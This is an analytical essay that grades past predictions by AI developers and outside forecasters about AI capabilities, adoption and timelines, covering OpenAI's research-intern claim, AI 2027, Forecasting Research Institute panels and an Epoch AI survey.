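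To meet Anthropic's definition, a system must have Nobel-level ability in most disciplines and be able to work alone for up to weeks at a time, use any interface that a person doing digital work can use, and interact with the physical world.

The best evidence of Nobel-level ability comes from mathematics. Zvi reported in November 2026 that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A person who had done this alone would rank among the great mathematicians. But Claude had a human partner, and the definition also requires this level of ability in most other disciplines.

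The evidence on long tasks is much weaker. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Anthropic's models may do better, but probably not by enough to work reliably for weeks. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI's newest model matches Anthropic's on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

Anthropic could still be right if progress speeds up sharply. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal index of capabilities has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks AI's help with research probably explains most of the acceleration by October 2026, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Even at the faster rate, a few months is very little time to go from completing 35% of day-long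 tasks to working reliably for weeks, so the forecast will probably not come true on time, although the part about mathematics may be right.

### Agents and engineers in 2025

In his New Year essay *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI believed the first AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The word "may" makes the forecast too weak to grade strictly. But because Altman runs the company that was about to sell the agents, a reader could reasonably have concluded that he thought this outcome was likely.

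The first of the sentence's two claims is true if even a few agents were doing real work somewhere. Redwood Research estimates that AI was writing about half of Anthropic's merged code by October 2025. Much of that code presumably came from Claude Code, which is an agent, so the first claim was arguably true.

The second claim did worse, even at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, and the agents' total running time stayed below the hours that people worked until June. If agents hadn't changed an ordinary day at OpenAI by the end of 2025, they probably hadn't changed output much at most other companies. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and in October $2,400 worth. So Altman was probably right about the direction but at least half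 a year too early.

Zuckerberg said on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2025 that Meta and other companies would "probably" have an AI that year that could effectively be a mid-level engineer. He expected it to be expensive to run at first, and he didn't say that it would replace Meta's engineers in 2025. He was predicting what AI would be able to do, so counting layoffs is the wrong way to grade his forecast.

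No accepted test exists for a mid-level engineer's work, but OpenAI's figures give a rough idea. In March 2026, three months after the deadline, its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help and 13% of four-to-eight-hour ones. An engineer who needed help with three quarters of half-day tasks would seem junior. However, the tasks came from a research organisation, and some may have been harder than ordinary software work, so the forecast can only be rated "probably missed".

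The forecast may not have been off by long. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported in November that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal OpenAI poll said they would rather have the company's newest model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. But people can prefer a tool to a colleague even if the tool can't do the colleague's job, since a model is available at any hour and can run as several copies at once. The poll is also tiny, and everyone in it works for the company that makes the model.

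Zuckerberg later predicted that within 12 to 18 months AI would be writing most of the code for Meta's own work on coding agents. This was a prediction about adoption, and checking it would require Meta to report the share of code that AI writes for that same work.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement that it had created an automated research intern is the most prominent case of a developer saying it had met a public target on time. Altman was cautious when he first described the target. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes him in October 2025 as calling the September date "plausible", and on X he called it an internal goal that the company might totally fail to meet. He also wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of specialised AI chips.

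In September, OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The target no longer included the number of chips. This definition is easy to meet because it sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much people can help.

Over the six months before the announcement, OpenAI's researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An intervention could be anything from a one-sentence correction to an afternoon of debugging, and OpenAI's figure doesn't distinguish between them. Human interns need guidance too, so this is consistent with the announcement, but researchers could not usually hand over a day's work and come back to a finished result.

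The measurements have other weaknesses. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and it excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those tasks failed more often than the rest, as Mullins's unverified forecasts probably did, the reported success rates are too high. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and presumably kept for themselves the ones they expected an agent to get wrong.

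Several other figures in the announcement measure how much people used the agents. For instance, fewer people attended the office hours that teams held to help researchers with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This is decent evidence that agents are good at troubleshooting, but it doesn't show that they can do research tasks lasting several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) and other press reports relied on the same figures, so they don't independently confirm them.

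On 18 November OpenAI published a fuller set of results.

| Length of task for a person | Completed without help, March 2026 | Completed without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Neither row covers the tasks of a few days that the definition mentions. In October, the share of tasks that agents completed was 11 percentage points lower for tasks twice as long. If it dropped by the same amount with every further doubling, agents would complete about 13% of three-day tasks without help. Two data points are far too few to make this extrapolation reliable, and agents would complete more of those tasks with help. But it suggests that agents "can carry out" some of these tasks, though not most.

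The rise from March is large, but OpenAI warns that part of it may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae. Results also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching the training, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, mistakenly describes the last figure as a 75% failure rate, but agents may have finished many of the remaining tasks with a person's help.

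Naam estimated from OpenAI's data that a task can take no longer than about 16 minutes if agents are to complete it 80% of the time, even after he allowed for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. He got about nine minutes from similar data published by Google. Forecasts based on METR's tests imply a figure 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data. Part of that gap may come from how people measure task length. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a gap of more than threefold. Naam's standard is also demanding for an intern, since few people in their first months at a laboratory would finish 80% of multi-day tasks alone.

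Agents contributed little to the ideas behind new models. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and one said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These accounts don't contradict the intern claim, which was about carrying out well-defined tasks, but they show that the claim leaves out much of research.

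OpenAI is raising money on the promise of rapid progress, so it benefits from appearing to meet its targets. Yet it published the unflattering intervention figure itself. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that weekend for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules. That makes the announcement look less like advertising, though it doesn't make the measurements more reliable.

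OpenAI probably met the goal as it defined it in September 2026, but probably not on a stricter reading, in which a researcher can hand over a three-day task and usually get back a good result. OpenAI could have prevented this disagreement by publishing a test in October 2025. It could have promised, for instance, that agents would complete half of 100 randomly chosen three-day tasks to the satisfaction of outside reviewers, with at most two interventions per task.

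### Claims that came true or were too cautious

Some developers have predicted the timing of AI progress correctly or expected too little. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* predicted that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. OpenAI was "pretty confident" that it would have systems that could make more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. The first prediction was clearly right, since the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is not a small discovery, even if Claude did only part of the work.

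However, "very small discoveries" is a very low bar, and a critic could argue that AI had already made some when OpenAI wrote this. The second prediction seems too cautious by more than a year if it is about AI in general, but OpenAI was writing about its own systems, and Claude is Anthropic's.

In August 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model could seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour of conversation. Most people who use current models would probably agree that this happened by August 2026. The table omits this forecast because he said "could", but counting only the confident claims from 2023 would make him look like a worse forecaster than he was.

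Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, extended the trend in METR's measurements and predicted in 2025 that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Whether he was right depends on how often a model has to succeed, which his prediction didn't specify. On METR's measurements, models had reached twelve hours at 50% success by early 2026, but the best model managed four hours at 80% success. At OpenAI, agents completed only 35% of tasks of roughly that length in October.

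Anthropic underestimated demand for its products. According to the French technology site Clubic, Amodei said in May 2026 that the company had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth a year, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter.

An annualised rate exaggerates how wrong Anthropic's plan was after three months. Revenue growing eightyfold a year roughly triples each quarter, while revenue growing tenfold a year rises by a factor of about 1.8. By the end of March Anthropic would have had about 70% more revenue than it had planned for, which is a serious error but much smaller than an eightfold one. The eightyfold figure also comes from the company itself, and one quarter is too short to judge a forecast for a year.

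Anthropic's growth plan is unusual in this record because the company had to buy computing capacity based on it. If demand had fallen short, Anthropic would have been paying for unused machines. That gave it a reason to be cautious that an executive answering an interviewer's question doesn't have, but one case isn't enough to show that this is why the plan was low.

### Jessica Taylor's yearly evaluation

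Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, compiled *2025 in AI predictions* and graded older predictions in it. She concludes that the predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI's progress.

She graded twelve predictions about that year, made between 2023 and 2025. She marked one correct, one partly correct, and the other ten false, mostly false or probably false. Nine of those ten expected too much of AI. The AI critic Gary Marcus made the correct one, which was that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

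Taylor made the tenth false prediction herself, and unlike the others, it underestimated AI. In 2023 she guessed that AI would still fail at some word puzzles that people find easy, and she later admitted that language models had improved more than she expected.

One clear miss was an anonymous forecaster's prediction that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score by then was 37.2%.

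In another missed forecast, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. None of OpenAI's models solved one that year, so the prediction has a Brier score of 0.36, somewhat worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have received. The forecast looks better a year later because the Riemann Hypothesis is one of those problems. McLau was wrong about the date and the company but roughly right about how fast AI would improve at mathematics.

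Taylor's result isn't a general failure rate because, as she acknowledges, her list has selection bias. Suppose 1,000 people have opinions about next year's AI, and their guesses are evenly spread around the truth. If only the 50 most optimistic people publish their predictions, nearly all the published predictions will be too optimistic, even though the group was right on average. Her finding is still useful to someone who has just read a bold claim, because bold claims are the kind of prediction that tends to enter her list.

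It provides less evidence about developers in particular, because only three of the twelve predictions come from people who run AI companies: Musk, Amodei and Taelin. She graded all three as false, though in Amodei's case this was partly because she doesn't consider the number of lines a relevant measure of AI's share of coding. She also chose the predictions and was the only grader.

Several predictions on her list by heads of AI firms have deadlines at the end of 2026. Emad Mostaque, who founded Stability AI, predicted that by then AI would probably do any job that can be done remotely on a computer better, faster and more cheaply. That looks like another miss. Bindu Reddy, who runs Abacus.AI, made a claim that was far easier to get right but far less likely to be quoted. She said that AGI able to automate work was at least 18 months away, and so far she has been right.

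### Capability, adoption and effect

The table has nine capability claims. Anthropic's claim about powerful AI is still open. Of the other eight, three came true and five did not, a success rate of 38%. Fye and colleagues found the same rate for technology forecasts up to ten years ahead, but the match means very little because, with only eight cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 76%.

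The grading matters as much as the sample size. A grader who rejects OpenAI's definition of an intern and requires 80% reliability for Schrittwieser's forecast of an eight-hour day would count one success in eight. Counting both of those forecasts as successes, along with Zuckerberg's, which came true months late, would raise the total to four. Musk's two claims are also nearly the same, and adding Mostaque's would lower the success rate further.

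None of the three claims about adoption was clearly accurate: Altman's was too hedged to grade properly, Amodei's prediction about code came true late, and Anthropic's growth plan was too low. Keenable counts Marc Benioff's target of a billion AI agents for Salesforce as another miss, but that was a corporate goal, not a forecast. The only claim about effects, the second half of Altman's sentence, had not obviously come true by its date.

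These results are consistent with Wise's finding that people predict technical changes better than their effects, but they can't confirm it because almost none of the developers' predictions about effects can be graded yet. Developers have made many predictions about jobs and economic growth, the kind that matter most to workers and legislators, but most of the prominent ones have deadlines in 2027 or later.

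Capability claims differ more from each other than from adoption claims. The three that came true were about limited abilities, such as making a small discovery or doing a day's work on a well-specified task. Four of the five failed claims were that AI would match or surpass people, whether in general, at theorem proving, or over an unlimited time, and the fifth was about an entire occupation. Such broad claims are harder to satisfy because one persistent weakness makes them false. This is a reason to give a narrow capability claim a noticeably better chance than a sweeping one, even when the same executive makes both.

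Much of the record also depends on developers' own figures. OpenAI announced that it had met its intern goal, and Anthropic supplied the growth rate showing that its plan was too low. Amodei also judged his own forecast, calling it "absolutely true", but on the fairest reading that was wrong. The grades for Zuckerberg's claim and both of Altman's rest largely on OpenAI's internal data or on estimates of Anthropic's code. Outsiders can't rerun a task that an OpenAI researcher gave to an agent in October, although they can check the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with a computer, as long as the Lean file states the right theorem.

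Independent evaluators have begun to get access to AI developers' internal data. METR looked at Anthropic's data before estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. METR published its conclusion, but according to Naam, Anthropic made it remove the most compelling evidence from the report.

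## How outside forecasters did on the same developments

Most of the AI developers' capability claims whose deadlines have passed did not come true. Developers may be poor forecasters, or AI may just be hard to forecast. Finding out which requires comparing the accuracy of their forecasts with that of other people's forecasts of the same events.

Suppose a chief executive predicts that AI will pass some test by the end of 2026, a panel of professors predicts 2035, and AI passes it in mid-2028. The executive's date was a year and a half too early, and the panel's was about seven years too late. But anyone comparing the two forecasts in 2027 would count only the executive's as wrong, because the panel's date wouldn't have arrived yet.

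Redwood Research's forecast of when AI would write 90% of Anthropic's code was much closer than Amodei's, but Redwood made its forecast seven months later, when it could see how far the company still had to go.

### AI 2027 and its pace of progress

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people. The group later graded the story's numerical predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had gone at about 65% of the story's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

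A *pace of progress* of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion when the story came out. In the story, AI companies reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months later, but OpenAI took about six months, reaching that figure in October. Dividing 2.5 by 6 gives a pace of about 0.4.

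OpenAI's annualised revenue was $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion predicted in the story. Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of the bug-fixing test, were well behind. The group had expected them to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 74.5%. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) puts the results closer to the prediction, with 80% for Opus 4.1 and 82% for a newer model in late September. The higher scores probably come from letting a model try each problem several times and submit its best attempt.

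The grade for METR's time horizon at 80% success depends on the curve used for comparison. Progress was on schedule against a typical run of the group's own model, at 1.04 times the predicted pace. Against the group's published graph, which contained an error, it was 0.66 times the predicted pace. Readers in April 2025 saw only the published curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for what the group told the public.

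The item furthest behind was *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up the people who develop it. The group was mostly wrong about the starting point. After AI Futures Project published the story, METR reported a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, and the group lowered its estimate of uplift for that period. For example, if the group had predicted that uplift would rise from 30% in early 2025 to 60% by December, but it actually rose from 5% to 30%, uplift would have grown almost as much as predicted. Its pace would still be graded as zero, because it ended the year at the level where the group thought it had started. Such a grade is fair for the level of uplift but misleading about its growth, and AI Futures Project, in a reply to a reader, called the grade it gave arguably too harsh.

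The overall figure also depends on how the group combined its grades. It averaged the results for each category, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Both figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which was close to schedule.

By the summer of 2026 the group had raised its estimate to about 75%, and in August AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the increase reflects faster progress. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the story's authors wrote that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction and that valuation was roughly back on trend. But the group had also stopped counting its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including its SWE-bench prediction, which was far off, so the earlier and later estimates don't measure quite the same thing.

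Other predictions in the story were less accurate. The story gives the leading company an advantage of three to nine months over its rivals, but the group put the real gap among the top American companies at two months or less. By August 2026 China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the story. The group thinks its biggest error was its forecast of public concern about AI, which barely rose in the poll it had chosen.

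At 75% of the story's pace, two years of its events would take 32 months, so the group's dates would be off by months. Most of the group expected slower progress than the story describes. Eli Lifland, one of its members, expected an AI that could outperform the best human programmers to arrive in 2030, while the story has one in March 2027. In a 2025 reply under *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, the group put their median dates between about 2028 and 2033.

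### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on AI and other dangers compared specialists with *superforecasters*, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance, and specialists had given it 8.6%. The superforecasters' forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Across the Olympiad and three written benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists gave them 24.6%.

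The participants underestimated progress in software but overestimated it in industrial equipment. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air would capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the specialists' median was 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost much more than either group had predicted.

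The typical participant's forecasts were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than the rule that extended the trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly.

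The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies. In late 2025, the median expert on the panel expected the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

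That looks like an error of about five years, but the test had only 15 problems, as one reader pointed out, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. When the panel answered, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. The experts' forecast was clearly too low, but missing by about three programming problems is not much evidence of how well they understand AI.

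Forecasters made a similar mistake a few months later about METR's time horizon. This mistake is harder to dismiss because the measure draws on many more tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Naam's later figure of four hours for the best model would mean that the time horizon passed both medians months before the end of the year.

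The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. Around the same time, Anthropic was describing a doubling time of about four months, which would turn 1.5 hours in April into about 6.4 hours by the end of December. The experts may have distrusted the recent acceleration or started from the much slower average of earlier years.

The panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis stands, this happened in 2026, 14 years before the deadline. That fits the panel's forecast, but without its probabilities for earlier years we can't tell how much the early date should surprise its members. McLau gave the same 60% chance to an OpenAI model solving one of the problems in 2025, which was a year too early.

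### Predictions about a single year

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers the most useful comparison for 2025 because it analyses 421 people's answers to the same questions. Most of the respondents were recruited through X and a newsletter about AI, and the group was unusually bullish. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

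| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; an expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
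| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. Three of the five were at least slightly too low, one was nearly exact and one was too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model that raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, which helped some respondents. The revenue forecast was far too low. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but the correct figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Those forecasts would have been too low even from the correct starting figure, because tripling it gives only $19.2 billion and revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

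People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their short-term forecasts as those who expected them later. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had no clear relation to how likely participants thought various catastrophes were by 2100. Accurately predicting next year's benchmark results is therefore not much reason to trust a forecaster more about AGI.

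Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has forecast AI for years, came third in the survey. Her forecasts were too high for nearly every benchmark and much too low for revenue, which she expected to reach about $17 billion. The only benchmark she forecast too low was FrontierMath, and she made that forecast a week before OpenAI's announcement.

She has erred in both directions. Her influential 2020 model assumed that better algorithms would make AI training about 30% more efficient each year. A later retrospective, quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put the true rate at about 200%. The 30% assumption alone was enough to make the model's dates much too late, because over five years efficiency grows less than fourfold at 30% a year but 243-fold at 200%.

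In January 2026 she listed five tasks she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do by December, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by mid-August AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of that year's Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it had also met, at least in spirit, one of the 20% predictions, a publishable mathematics paper. No AI had organised a wedding, and she wasn't sure that one could organise a child's birthday party. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, so her 2026 forecasts were too pessimistic about capabilities, although she had been too optimistic about benchmarks the year before. She graded the forecasts herself, with help from two AI models. She also noted that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easy for AI.

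The annual State of AI Report (2026), edited by the investor Nathan Benaich, has the longest record of this kind. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 (48%) were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Giving half credit for the partly right predictions raises the success rate to 57%.

Benaich's team scored 75%, counting half credit, on what companies would build and sell, but 38% each on investment and geopolitics, which had only four predictions apiece. Most misses were about timing. In 2023, for example, the team predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. Nobody had by the deadline, but companies soon passed that amount. The gap between the team's 48% and the 38% for developers' capability claims is meaningless because the questions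 are so different. Many of the report's predictions concern deals, laws and market values, and the team tries to choose unlikely events.

### Situational Awareness after two years

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected a race between the United States and China. Two informal evaluations of the essay appeared in 2026. Both were written with a lot of help from Claude, which is a reason to check their verdicts before relying on them.

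The more recent one grades eight predictions. Three were on track, including his forecast of enormous data centre spending, which companies had exceeded. Another was that better chips and better algorithms would together increase the effective computing power behind the best models about tenfold a year. Four predictions, including AGI by 2027, were not yet due.

The evaluation marks one prediction as wrong, that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fall far behind. In mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind the leading private models, and the AI Futures Project estimated the Chinese gap at about seven months. One reader objected that investors clearly still thought private models had a lasting advantage. The small gap doesn't rule that out, because a lead of a few months can earn a company a lot of money even if it doesn't keep a technology from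 a rival country for long. Aschenbrenner's argument for treating models as state secrets depends on a longer lead.

The earlier evaluation called revenue his clearest miss. He had roughly projected revenue of $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026, and the highest estimate in March was $60 billion. But the deadline was still months away, and at the 2025 growth rate, revenue would grow from $60 billion to over $100 billion in about four months.

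### Forecasts that keep moving

Most forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet, but they have changed a lot. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked published AI researchers when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer in the 2022 survey gave a 50% chance by 2060. In the survey a year later, which had 2,778 respondents, that date was 2047. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a "general AI" was several decades away in 2020 and around 2031 at the end of 2024. It was 2033 in February 2026 and October 2032 that July.

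The move from 2060 to 2047 shows only that researchers, as a group, changed their minds after a year that included the release of ChatGPT, as people should when they get new evidence. The researchers of 2022 may have been wrong, but nobody can tell until the event happens.

A forecaster's date for AGI can move later without the forecaster changing their mind. If they think AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, their median date is always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later after each year without AGI.

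Repeated moves in one direction are more worrying, because researchers who can predict that next year's survey will give an earlier date should give that date now. The Metaculus median kept getting earlier for a long time before 2025, which suggests that forecasters reacted too slowly to each new model. Since then the date has moved both ways, which is closer to what we would expect from forecasters who use the evidence well.

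A forecast can also seem to change when only the wording of the question has changed. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines that beat people at every task gave 2116 for the automation of every occupation, although the two questions sound almost alike. Metaculus has a second, easier question about "weakly general" AI, and its median forecast in July 2026 was August 2028, four years earlier than the median for the harder question. The AI Futures Project decided in August 2026 that its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as technically possible. If companies or governments slow it down, those forecasts will be impossible to grade.

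### Do developers err early and experts late?

Much of this evidence fits the hypothesis that developers expect too much too soon, while expert panels are too cautious about benchmarks. Testing it requires questions that both groups answered, and very few exist.

| Question | Developer | Outside forecaster | Outcome | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of Anthropic's code | Amodei: by September 2025 | Redwood Research: December 2025 to June 2026 | Probably May to September 2026 | Yes, but Redwood forecast later |
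| AI completes eight-hour tasks | Schrittwieser: mid-2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts: 2030, at 80% success | Met by early 2026 at 50% success; three to four hours at 80% | Mostly; Schrittwieser gave no success rate |
| What agents do in 2025 | Altman: may join the workforce and change firms' output | AI Futures Project: useful to programmers, unreliable elsewhere | Close to the outside forecast | Loosely |
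| Tiny, very valuable companies | Altman: ten people and $1 billion, "pretty soon" | Forecasting Research Institute's experts: three firms of up to five people worth $10 billion each, by 2032 | Open | No |
| AGI | Hassabis: 2028 or 2029 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts: 2050, if before 2100 | Open | No |

Hassabis and the panel used different definitions of AGI, so the two-decade gap between their dates may not reflect a disagreement. Hassabis requires a machine that could invent a theory like relativity. The panel's definition requires one that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all the useful non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. Most of the panel must also agree that AGI exists. A machine could meet either definition without meeting the other.

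The question about eight-hour tasks best supports the hypothesis. If the time horizon at 80% success kept doubling every four to seven months from its level in May 2026, it would reach eight hours between about October 2026 and February 2027. Even if Schrittwieser's forecast required 80% success, his date would be only a few months too early, while the median expert's would be about three years too late and the superforecasters' median of 2028 would be a year or more too late.

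Some outside forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project, Cotra and the 421 survey respondents all predicted higher SWE-bench scores than models achieved in 2025. These people follow AI closely, and many of them think it may soon be dangerous. The outside forecasts that predicted developments too late came mainly from the Forecasting Research Institute's broader groups. So whether a panel's forecasts are too early or too late seems to depend more on who joins it than on whether its members work for a developer.

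The claim about developers is also hard to test on benchmarks, because developers' leaders rarely predict scores and instead talk about machines that are smarter than any person or can replace an engineer. Benchmark scores tend to rise before AI becomes equally useful at work. SWE-bench scores were above 80% at the end of 2025, yet months later OpenAI's agents still needed help with most of its researchers' longer tasks. An expert who judges AI by its usefulness at work may guess too low on the next benchmark, and an executive who judges it by benchmarks may expect it to replace an engineer sooner than it can. If so, the two groups' forecasts differ partly because people ask them about different things.

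Revenue is an exception to the pattern for developers. Anthropic's own plan for 2026 was far too low in the first quarter, and the outside forecasters in the survey had made the same mistake for 2025.

Schrittwieser works for a developer, but anyone could have extended METR's published measurements as he did. The experts who answered in April 2026 had the same measurements and more recent ones.

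## Deciding whether a past record applies to a current AI claim

Musk was wrong about 20 of his 21 dates for self-driving Teslas. That is a good reason to doubt his next date for a car, but hardly a reason to doubt an Anthropic researcher who extends a published trend by a year. An old record helps with a new claim only if the things that made the old predictions succeed or fail are also present in the new case. Six questions help to check this:

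1. Is the claim about capability, adoption or effects?
2. How far away is the deadline?
3. Does a measured trend support the claim, and does it measure the thing claimed?
4. What does the speaker know that other people don't?
5. What does the speaker gain if people believe the claim?
6. How much control does the speaker have over the outcome, or over what counts as success?

### Cases where the answers change the verdict

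In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting what the world would look like in 2026. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect much slower change than he does, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. But his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong even about the direction of change, as he has conceded. His record is therefore a reason to take his next claim about capabilities seriously, but not his next claim about social effects.

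A record of slow adoption is a good guide to a prediction that AI will put accountants out of work, because firms first have to buy the software and reorganise around it, which may take years. It is a misleading guide to a prediction that criminals will use AI to break into hospital computers, because the hospitals don't have to adopt anything. Kapoor and Narayanan made this distinction in May 2026, when they wrote that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs but not to misuse.

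The deadline matters because a speaker may be good at short forecasts and bad at longer ones. Musk correctly forecast, three months ahead, that Cybercab production would start in April 2026. Someone judging that forecast by his record on self-driving would have given it about a 5% chance. Factory schedules would have been a better comparison.

A past trend supports a prediction only if it measures the thing being predicted. METR's past time horizons are a sensible basis for predicting its next ones, and experts who expected slower growth in 2026 were too cautious. They are a worse basis for predicting what work researchers can hand over to an agent. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's internal tasks was far below what METR's tests implied.

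Inside knowledge can matter a lot when forecasting only a few weeks ahead. When Ajeya Cotra made her FrontierMath forecast, which proved too low, OpenAI was a week away from announcing a model that solved about 25% of the problems. Some of OpenAI's researchers presumably knew about the model. If one of them had predicted a sharp rise that week, it would have been wrong to judge that prediction by the success rate of outside forecasters.

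Anthropic's growth plan for 2026 was far too low for the first quarter, so someone who discounted every number from an AI company as hype would have misjudged it. Exaggerating the plan would have cost the company money.

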